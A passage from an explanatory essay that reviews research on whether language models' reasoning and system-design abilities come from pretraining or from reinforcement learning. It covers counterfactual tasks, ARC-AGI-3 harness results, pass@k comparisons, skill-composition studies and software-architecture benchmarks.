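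In base 9, for example, 25 + 38 is 64. The last digits add to thirteen, which is one nine and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. A model that has learned how carrying works should only need to carry at nine instead of ten, while one that has mostly learned what sums look like should tend to give the base-10 answer, 63.

GPT-4 solved some of the altered versions of most tasks, but did consistently worse on them than on the originals. It also did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Its success fell with distance from documented practice even though the arithmetic was no harder, which is close to what the combination view predicts. Wu and colleagues included simple questions to check whether the model had understood the new rule, so misunderstanding can't explain the whole drop.

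The drop doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked a procedure for addition, because people also slow down and make mistakes in base 9. The kind of mistake matters more. An answer of 63 means the model went back to the base-10 rule, whereas 65 looks like a slip in applying the base-9 rule. GPT-4 is also an old model that used little of the extended reasoning now common. The later Blocksworld results for o1-preview suggest that such reasoning greatly raises scores on unfamiliar versions of a task but doesn't bring them level with scores on familiar ones.

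### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing. The researchers could enlarge each puzzle one step at a time, and the larger versions follow the same rules but are less likely to appear in the training text. They reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

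Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen later said the reply began as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious.

The first objection was that the answers were too long for the models to write out. A tower of $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, and the models had to list every one. With 15 disks that is 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, the list needs over 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could produce. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write it, but the program is in many textbooks, so writing it is poor evidence of reasoning. The length limit explains the failures on the biggest towers, but accuracy had already collapsed by ten disks, where the list needs only about 10,000 tokens.

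The second objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. Six or more pairs cannot all cross if the boat holds only three people. The Apple researchers had tested such cases and counted every response as a failure, so a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

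Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Given only solvable river crossings, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. Eight disks take 255 moves, far too few to reach the output limit.

Solving the puzzle for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. More than five pairs need a boat that holds at least four people, and with that boat two pairs can cross, one pair can bring it back, and these two moves can be repeated until everyone is across. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but a model has to discover only the two repeated moves. Three pairs with a boat for two people need only 11 crossings but require a search. The length of a solution is therefore a bad measure of how hard it is to find, and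 any test that makes a design task "harder" by adding more of the same parts will have this problem.

Both sides were partly wrong about the Tower of Hanoi results. The models did fail at eight to ten disks, but this may have been because small errors accumulated, and voting on each move can remove such errors. Impossible tasks are worth including deliberately, because some specifications for a job queue can't be met and a good designer will say so.

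### Games without instructions

The combination view and the prediction view differ most on systems whose rules a model has to discover. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests models on such systems. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and accepts a few keys or clicks. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. A level ends when the player reaches its hidden goal, and the next level applies the same rules to a new layout. Twenty-five games are public, and the foundation keeps the rest private for testing.

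The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player uses. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that 100 per cent means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as a baseline set by first-time players. Trying every key everywhere will eventually solve some levels, but it scores badly because it uses so many actions.

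In March the best verified score on the unpublished games was 0.51 per cent. By July it was 7.78 per cent, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which describes the foundation's December results.

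A harness is software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the benchmark saturated, based on the higher score. The full test cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 with the standard harness, where the model needed more actions.

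The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models because everyone gets the same one, but the adapter seems a better guide to whether a model can work out an unfamiliar system. The adapter adds no information about the games, and a person who had to forget their reasoning after every move would do badly too. OpenAI had noticed this problem earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July, retaining reasoning and compressing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With these changes, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

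A harness can also supply part of the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and plan with it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33 per cent to 95.35 per cent. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because games that scored under 80 got a second run at a higher reasoning setting and the better score counted. The games were also public, so the harness's builders could see what it needed to handle. Even so, an 80-point gain with no change to the model's weights is about as clear a case of latent ability as anyone has published. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the model, since people instructed it to look for objects, variables and rules.

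Keeping the test games secret keeps their particular answers out of the training text, but people have written a great deal about puzzles with keys, switches and rotating blocks. Developers can also train models on the 25 public games and on thousands of imitations. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that worked under tighter conditions and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition. It ran an open-weight Qwen model for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. Its weights were not trained on the test games. It learned each game by trying short series of actions and keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. One of the selected entries switched to weights from reinforcement learning after six hours, so its method included general practice at this kind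 of work.

### What the models write down

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and kept compact notes as it played, in a shorthand it invented for the state of the board. In one game it recorded the level, the direction a central hub was facing, the length of each moving part, and what each control did. The earlier experiments used probes to look for this kind of representation, but anyone can read these notes directly. The model also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, which would be difficult if it weren't using the notes.

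Gary Marcus had argued for years that neural networks alone are not enough and that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating" but said that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only continue familiar text, although Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover a system that gets feedback from the games.

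Finishing a level requires exploring, guessing the goal and planning as well as learning the rules, so a score doesn't measure how quickly a model learned any particular rule. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues measured this separately in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026). They used 279 recordings of people playing 20 of the public games and identified 69 rules in the games' programs, such as one that rotates a piece. At every step, a model had to predict the next picture. Copying the previous picture gets 98.8 per cent of cells right, because most of the board doesn't change, so they scored only the cells that each rule altered.

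The best learner was a small 35-million-parameter network that isn't a language model. It had trained on other games and adjusted its weights after every move. It reached the researchers' standard, an average accuracy of 70 per cent, on half of the rules within 36 occurrences and on 62 per cent within 100. A Qwen language model that read the same history as text, with its weights fixed, came second but reached the standard on less than half as many rules. A lookup method that searched for the same local arrangement of cells earlier in the game learned no new rules after about 100 occurrences, so retrieval from the game's own history wasn't enough.

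The small network had also learned the game less evenly than you would expect from its scores. It predicted moves it had never seen, which it couldn't have done by memorising examples, but its accuracy on clicks dropped sharply on the second level, which had the same rules and a new layout. Strong players succeed by keeping notes or testing a program. The language model could do neither, and it had to write out 4,096 cells at a time. A player that needed dozens of examples of every rule was unlikely to use fewer actions than most people.

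These games are easier to figure out than a job queue in several ways. As Onoda and colleagues note, the same action in the same state always has the same result, nothing happens until the player acts, and almost everything that matters is visible on the board. A queue's workers crash at random while other jobs are still running, and from the outside a slow worker looks exactly like a crashed one. A player who presses a key twice in ARC-AGI-3 and gets two different results has misunderstood the rule, but an engineer who sees the same thing in a queue may have understood it perfectly.

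## Which kind and stage of training supplies the ability

The models that did best on ARC-AGI-3 were trained on text and images and with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their scores which of these supplied the ability. Predicting text may already have given the networks what they needed, with later training only making the ability easier to bring out, or later training may have built something new.

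### What an untrained network can compute

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) presents an extreme case of the first possibility. It proves that a language model can run any algorithm, even if its weights are random.

The proof uses a Lag system, a very simple computer with a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first two symbols, adds the matching rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If a rule turns "ab" into "c", the string "abba" becomes "bbac". With the right rules, such a system can do anything a computer can, given enough time and a long enough string. Lewandowski and colleagues chose one that can, with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. A language model that gets every rule right can also do this if it is given two symbols at a time and its outputs are added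 to the end of the string.

For Llama 4, an automated search found a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the input) that made the model follow all 1,857 rules. An untrained network can't follow instructions, so Lewandowski and colleagues left its weights random and trained two other networks around it, one to turn each symbol into an input for it and one to turn its output back into a symbol. In tests with 30 random initialisations of three architectures, this always worked once the untrained network was large enough. They conclude that training on language makes a model more "programmable", meaning easier to direct, but doesn't give it its computing power.

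The proof is sound, but it is little evidence that either model can design systems. Llama 4's prompt contains the complete list of rules, so at each step the model only has to look one up. The untrained network gets the rules from its two trained helpers. To make either one design a job queue, someone would also have to write an algorithm for designing queues into the starting string, just as they would have to install such a program on a new laptop.

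### How much help "latent" allows

If a model can compute anything given the right prompt, a clear definition of "latent" needs limits on both the effort and the information used to draw out an ability. Otherwise, a model could get a finished design from its prompt with no effort, which wouldn't show that it can design.

We can count this information roughly in bits. Each rule of the Lag system produces one of 249 symbols, which takes about 8 bits to specify, so the whole list of rules contains at most about 15,000 bits. A checker that picks a correct answer out of 1,024 attempts supplies at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. If a model designs a working queue with 10 bits of help from the checker, nearly all of the design came from the model.

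### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested what reinforcement learning adds by giving models repeated attempts at mathematics problems, programming problems and questions about images. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts rose, the base models generally caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

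In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
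| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

The narrowing is less certain than the rest. Most of the drop on new problems came after step 150, when single-attempt success rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. The model was probably fitting the 2,000 training problems too closely. A model trained with a different algorithm finished slightly ahead of the base model on the new problems at 256 attempts, and the models trained with each of the six algorithms did so on MATH500, an easier set.

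There is better evidence that the model could already produce the solutions before training. On 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, and found a valid solution in five of the six clear cases. Programming gives stronger evidence, because guessing almost never passes a set of tests. In the listed results, which cover part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, 19 of which the starting model had also solved.

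However, the starting models in the programming experiments had already been through instruction training. Even a true base model may have seen worked solutions during midtraining, as Olmo 3 did. So the ability that Yue's results trace to training before reinforcement learning didn't necessarily come from predicting ordinary text.

### How the curves cross

A model can improve on average and still fall behind at large $k$, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the problems require a standard job queue and half an unusual one, such as a queue behind a one-way link. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves the standard problems 30 per cent of the time and the unusual ones 2 per cent. Afterwards, it solves the standard problems 90 per cent of the time and the unusual ones 0.1 per cent.

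| Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

The curves cross at the seventh attempt. The trained model can still design unusual queues, since it would solve nearly all of them in 10,000 attempts, but it now succeeds so rarely that 100 attempts usually aren't enough.

The most common training algorithm in these studies, GRPO, shows why this could happen. For each problem it takes a group of attempts, often eight, and gives attempt $i$ a score of

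$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a 2 per cent success rate, that happens 85 per cent of the time. Standard problems provide most of the training signal, and a model that learns to give the standard design more often may start giving it for unusual problems too.

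### Getting more from a base model without training it

Part of the base models' poor performance on single attempts comes from formatting errors rather than weak reasoning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models often make such errors, and that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raise their scores on MATH500. Yue and colleagues left such examples out so that both versions of a model got the same prompt. That was fair, but it makes the measured gain from reinforcement learning larger than the gain in mathematical ability.

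Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got more from base models by changing only how they draw answers from them. Their method favours whole answers that the model considers probable. If the model gives an answer $x$ the probability $p(x)$, the method aims to draw it with probability proportional to $p(x)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 3 per cent and 97 wrong ones have 1 per cent each. With $\alpha=4$, the correct answer's share rises to

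$$\frac{3^4}{3^4+97\times 1^4}=\frac{81}{178}\approx 46\%.$$

There are too many possible answers to list, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep changes that make the whole answer more probable. With a single final answer per problem, it matched and sometimes beat a leading reinforcement-learning method.

The method uses extra computation but no checker, examples or training, so it adds no information about which answers are right. Where it works, the model already had the ability, and extra computation was enough to bring it out. The method would make results worse if the model's most probable answer were wrong, as sceptics predict for a queue with an unusual constraint. It also can't help much if the model almost never produces a correct answer.

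### Learning to combine functions

Problems that the base model almost never solves are a better place to look for new abilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made such problems from 25 functions that transform strings, for instance by reordering or filtering characters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B first learned what each one does. It then practised on nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), with only a right-or-wrong grade and no definitions. The tests used functions that had been absent from this second stage:

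| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions for pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The last model also solved about 15 per cent of problems with four functions, so it had learned something about combining functions in general, though imperfectly. If its only errors were independent slips on single functions, then given its 64 per cent on pairs, it would have solved 51 per cent of problems with three functions and 41 per cent with four. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target number by arithmetic. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills, but had practised combining only string functions, solved 35 per cent of the three-step puzzles.

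Yuan and colleagues think this explains why Sun and colleagues found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually couldn't use them together, since nothing in that training rewarded combining them. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports their explanation. It joined ordinary mathematics problems so that each answer was needed for the next problem. Models trained on chains of two problems did better on chains of three than models trained on single problems, with accuracy rising from 40 to 69 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter model.

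Some combinations remain harder than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the structure of a model's Countdown solutions during reinforcement learning. The model learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before lopsided ones, and it still struggled with expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). One possible reason is that the model must write down the first number before it has worked out the rest. A model has the same problem when it chooses a queue's storage in the first paragraph of a design, before working out what the rest of the system needs.

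It is less clear that combining functions was new to Llama, whose training text included many programs with nested function calls. If one worked example in the prompt produced the same improvement, the skill would count as latent. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. The same doubt applies to this claim, because it is hard to tell a rare ability from a missing one without knowing the pretraining text.

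### Studies that control the earlier training

Researchers have since tried to remove this doubt by controlling what a model learns before reinforcement learning starts. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model an unfamiliar arithmetic with 11 numbers, written as arbitrary symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards through the steps or undo them in reverse order.

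The researchers taught some copies only the forward method, some only the backward method, and others both, then gave all of them reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only copies stalled at about 60 per cent and the backward-only copies at about 50 per cent. The copies taught both methods exceeded 95 per cent, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem. No copy developed a method it hadn't been taught.

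Someone designing a job queue has a similar choice. They can follow a job forwards from its arrival, or start from a failure, such as a customer being charged twice, and work backwards to what could have caused it. If the result carries over to system design, a model could learn when to work backwards by practising on graded designs, but only if its earlier training had included examples of how to do it.

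Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled everything from the start. They pretrained networks with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of made-up word problems, each with two to ten arithmetic operations, and counted an answer only if every step was right. The effect of reinforcement learning then depended on the problems used for practice:

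- Practice within the familiar range improved single attempts but not pass@128, as in Yue's results.
- Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the network already solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems beyond the pretraining range.
- Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved, brought no such gains.

The third result is unsurprising given the GRPO formula. At a success rate of one in 10,000, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight answers contains a correct answer to learn from.

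Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining text used a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the text, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skills over to it. When it made up 1 per cent, or 100 million tokens, all of it simple two-step problems, the networks learned to solve problems with up to 20 steps in that setting. If the amount matters more than the share, pretraining text easily contains enough about job queues in general, but probably not enough about queues behind one-way links.

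Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the clearest case of a new procedure in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a language of 20 letters with rules for replacing short strings with single letters. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". They pretrained a network on single replacements, forwards and in reverse, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. That limit was too short to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time.

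Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that were absent from its pretraining data, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". The grade depended only on the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could also earn a reward, but they remained rare. A network fine-tuned on its own successful attempts instead copied the invalid steps along with the valid ones and stopped improving.

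Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated this with Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying logic circuits. The trained model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one step at a time, and it used a valid shortcut in every solution. The starting model rarely solved any, even in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

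The length limit made these problems hard. With more room, the starting models might have solved many of them one step at a time, as Qwen did on 39 of 40 circuits that fitted. So although reinforcement learning created a new procedure here, it may not have enabled the models to solve problems they couldn't already have solved by writing more.

The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. Reinforcement learning did not produce the same shortcuts in networks that had seen replacements just as often but had seen several in a row less often. Texts that work through a design from start to finish may likewise prepare a model better than the same facts scattered across many pages.

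Short training may partly explain why Krishnamurthy's models found no new methods. They trained for only 500 to 1,000 steps, while the shortcuts in Abdulsalam's study started to become common after about 5,000. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, but the difference fits *ProRL*'s argument that short training runs miss what longer ones can find.

The two sides now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. If a base model can already solve a problem given enough attempts, reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable. If the model has the parts but almost never combines them, practice on problems just beyond its reach can build procedures that it wouldn't have produced in a thousand attempts. Ten bits of help aren't enough to bring out these procedures, so they weren't latent in that limited sense. None of these studies produced an ability whose parts were missing from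 earlier training. This fits the combination view better than either of the others, although most of the controlled evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks. Outsiders can't repeat Yue's comparison on the leading commercial models without access to their versions from before reinforcement learning.

A model can also learn new methods from another model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they plotted. This is less surprising, because a written solution contains far more information than a grade. The 450-step run produced about 460,000 grades of at most 1 bit each, less than 60 kilobytes in total. Ricdomolm's 1930 coder also learned this way, from complete records of another agent's work.

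### Structure from programs with no language in them

If pretraining supplies the parts of the ability, program code is an obvious candidate for their source, but comparisons of pretraining with and without code give conflicting results. Code could help because it describes working systems, because it is strictly structured text with nested brackets and values to keep track of, or both. Training on data that have this kind of structure but describe nothing can separate the two explanations.

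In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) pretrained tiny transformers on such data. They started with a program that produced streams of abstract symbols by 28 rules, such as matching brackets, sorting lists, copying sequences and adding or removing items from a stack. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote the program over ten rounds. They kept a rewrite only if a network trained on its output went on to predict real text better. The programs could not produce English words.

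To compare the results, the researchers trained new networks on each program's output for 60,000 steps and on real text for 10,000. Converted from the reported averages into bits per byte, the losses on new text were roughly:

| Earlier training | Encyclopedia articles | Children's stories | Python (CodeParrot) | Python (CodeSearchNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 2.46 |
| Hand-written rules | 2.45 | 1.53 | 1.72 | 2.17 |
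| Rules improved by the search | 2.40 | 1.49 | 1.68 | 2.00 |

Training on meaningless symbols made the networks better at predicting English and one of two collections of Python code. These networks also got the best results on four kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld and Countdown.

Claude rewrote the programs with samples of the target text in its input, so the programs may reflect some knowledge of language. The hand-written rules lacked that influence and still lowered the loss on three of the four collections, so they are clearer evidence. Structure alone isn't enough, because training first on another published set of generated data made predictions of the encyclopedia articles slightly worse than no earlier training.

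Gu and colleagues used networks with only 690,000 parameters, and the advantage of their improved programs over the other generated data shrank to about a tenth of its early size as the networks trained longer on real text. They also cite evidence that larger networks can benefit. In an earlier study by Hu and colleagues, a billion-parameter model first trained on formal languages reached the same final loss with 33 per cent fewer tokens.

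Some of the structure that language models use can evidently come from sources other than language, so it would be useful to compare the talkie coders with a network pretrained on something other than prose. A network trained to track items on a stack has learned something close to counting the jobs in a queue, but it still has to learn from text or a prompt that customers object to being charged twice.

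## What language models have designed, and how the designs were tested

The models that researchers have tested on design were trained on code as well as prose, and most were also trained on images and with reinforcement learning, so their successes don't show what a model could learn from prose alone. Those successes are still evidence about whether models only complete patterns, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the testers checked. A model may know the facts in an engineering textbook and still produce a poor design, or produce a convincing design that fails when a computer runs it.

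### What models know about software design

*SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) tests language models' knowledge of software architecture, meaning a program's main parts and how they connect. It has 2,154 multiple-choice questions on eight topics from two standard textbooks. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered between 91 and 94 per cent correctly with no examples in the prompt.

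| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quality attributes, such as security and availability | 98.2% |
| Creational patterns (how programs create objects) | 97.1% |
| Behavioural patterns (how objects communicate) | 93.5% |
| Structural patterns (how objects fit together) | 91.8% |
| Practices for large systems | 90.8% |
| Architectural styles | 90.8% |
| Architecture for quantum computing | 90.3% |
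| Architectural solutions | 89.5% |

The last topic is the closest to design, because its questions ask which technique will give a system a required property. The average score on these questions fell from 95 per cent for those under 135 words to 87 per cent for those over 266, although on the test as a whole long questions were easier than short ones. Santilli and colleagues think that long questions about solutions mention more techniques that sound right, so the model has more to tell apart. The combination view would predict this, but the evidence is thin, because the long questions were not longer versions of the short ones, and the percentages imply that there were only 39 short ones.

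The models also had to answer within 10 tokens, or 16 for OpenAI's, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. A cheap model scored almost as well as the most expensive one, which suggests that scores are close to the test's ceiling. Models with these scores have probably learned that a job queue should wait for an acknowledgement, but the test only shows that they can pick the right answer out of four, and designers aren't given a list of answers to choose from.

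### Knowledge and reasoning about hardware

Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *QUARCH*, separated knowledge from reasoning in computer architecture, the design of processors, memory and the connections between them. Some of their 2,671 questions ask for a fact, such as what a certain component stores. Others ask the model to analyse how a system will behave, design a component or write code for one. These are the scores of five of the models:

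| Model | Recall | Analysis | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4% | 73.0% | 79.4% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 48.9% | 57.1% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.2% | 34.6% | 26.2% | 28.0% |

Across the ten main models, recall ranged from 84 to 91 per cent, while the combined score for the other three skills ranged from 34 to 73 per cent. Models with nearly the same knowledge therefore differed widely in how well they could use it. Guessing explains little of the gap between recall and the other skills, because even if every recall question were multiple-choice, correcting for lucky guesses would lower GPT-5.2's recall score only from 88 per cent to about 85.

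The gap is also much smaller for models that reason at length before answering. GPT-5.2 beat the version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning by 2 points on recall and by 22 to 33 points on the other skills, although part of that may be because it is a newer model. The design scores are the least certain. Judging by the percentages, there were only 42 design questions, so GPT-5.2's design score has a margin of error of about 12 points.

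Experts who read the answers found that models often lost track of a system's state and so misjudged how one event would affect the rest of the system. This would be a serious weakness when designing a job queue, where the risk of a double charge depends on what each machine has stored when a crash happens. Another common but more forgivable failure was assuming an unusual convention when a question didn't say how memory was addressed. Models could answer once the question stated the usual convention.

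Marking thousands of free-form answers by hand would take too long, so Prakash and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the grader. It agreed with the experts on 89.4 per cent of 925 answers, though the paper's introduction gives 85.5 per cent. The experts agreed with one another about 91 per cent of the time. Claude passed 47 answers that the experts failed and failed 51 that they passed, so its mistakes nearly cancel out in the average, but they could still favour one model over another.

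The same team tested whether this kind of knowledge helps with an actual design. Two open models had to arrange the memory of a chip that multiplies matrices, with ten turns per trial to improve the design. A simulator measured each design's area and energy use. After fine-tuning on worked answers to 45 related questions, Gemma 3 met the limits on both area and energy in 14 of 20 trials, up from 6, and Llama 3.3 did so in 19, up from 11. Text about how to reason about memory therefore made the models better at designing it. However, GPT-5.2 had written some of the explanations, so the smaller models may also have learned some of its general approach to problems.

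### Scoring a design on paper

Two good engineers can draw different diagrams for the same system, because one may show as a single component what the other divides into three. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation*, had to deal with this when they built R2ABench, a collection of 68 software projects from university courses and GitHub. A model reads a project's requirements and writes a diagram in a text format that a program can draw. The scoring then has three levels:

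1. A program checks that it can draw the diagram.
2. A language model pairs the diagram's components with those in a reference diagram, and may pair one component with several. A program then compares the relations, meaning the arrows between components.
3. A language model rates the diagram on qualities such as completeness, good sense and whether each part traces back to a requirement. The diagram doesn't have to match the reference to do well here.

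The score for relations combines precision $P$, the share of the model's arrows that are in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's arrows that the model drew:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference for a job queue has five arrows and the model draws eight, two of which match. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.4 and $F_1$ is about 0.31, even if the model included every component.

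Li and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models, each with a plain prompt and in three agent systems. Diagrams that passed the first level covered, on average, between 67 and 85 per cent of the reference's components, depending on the model and setup. The score for relations never exceeded 0.18. The most common structural error was an arrow that was not in the reference.

This result fits what a sceptic would predict, since naming a queue, a worker and a database is easier than working out how they interact, but incomplete references may explain part of it. The diagrams had about 27 unmatched arrows each, while the references averaged only 12 arrows. A diagram with all 12 reference arrows and 27 others would score 0.47. The course projects' references averaged 22.9 components and 8.8 arrows. Since 8.8 arrows can connect at most 17.6 components, an average of at least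 five components per reference had no connections. Some of the unmatched arrows are probably real connections that the students left out.

The researchers also checked for arrows in the reference that nobody could have inferred from the requirements. These made up 28 per cent of the missed arrows they sampled. Counting only arrows that follow directly from the requirements raised the overall score to about 0.11, so the models still missed many connections.

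The models ranked differently in the third-level ratings. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 got the highest marks for completeness and good sense but one of the lowest for relations. The judge was another OpenAI model, which might favour GPT-5. Its ratings also differed from those of human reviewers by more than one point on a five-point scale in 27 per cent of cases.

According to this judge, the diagrams covered only about half of the requirements that matter most for the architecture. In one example, an order system's payment calls must be reliable. A good diagram has to show a mechanism for this, such as a time limit and a retry, rather than just adding the word "reliable" or popular software that nobody asked for. However, a diagram could get credit for including a retry even if the system it describes would charge customers twice.

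The five tasks in *ArchBench* (Adnan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), all taken from earlier studies, illustrate other ways to score a design. Two score the model's text or code by its similarity to a reference. Like edit distance, this can miss a one-word change that ruins a design. A third counts how many links between documentation and code the model identifies correctly, which tests reading more than design. The last two run the original project's tests on code the model wrote. Adnan and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests shows the code works but not that the design is good.

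### A load balancer, step by step

A design that runs can be scored on its performance, without a reference design to compare it to. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Berkeley used language models to improve algorithms from computer systems research and measured the results in simulators. One task was load balancing for some large language models that are built from many smaller networks, called experts. Each token uses only a few experts, and the experts are spread over many graphics processors, or GPUs. If the busiest experts share a GPU, the other GPUs have to wait for it. A load balancer decides which experts to copy and where to put the copies.

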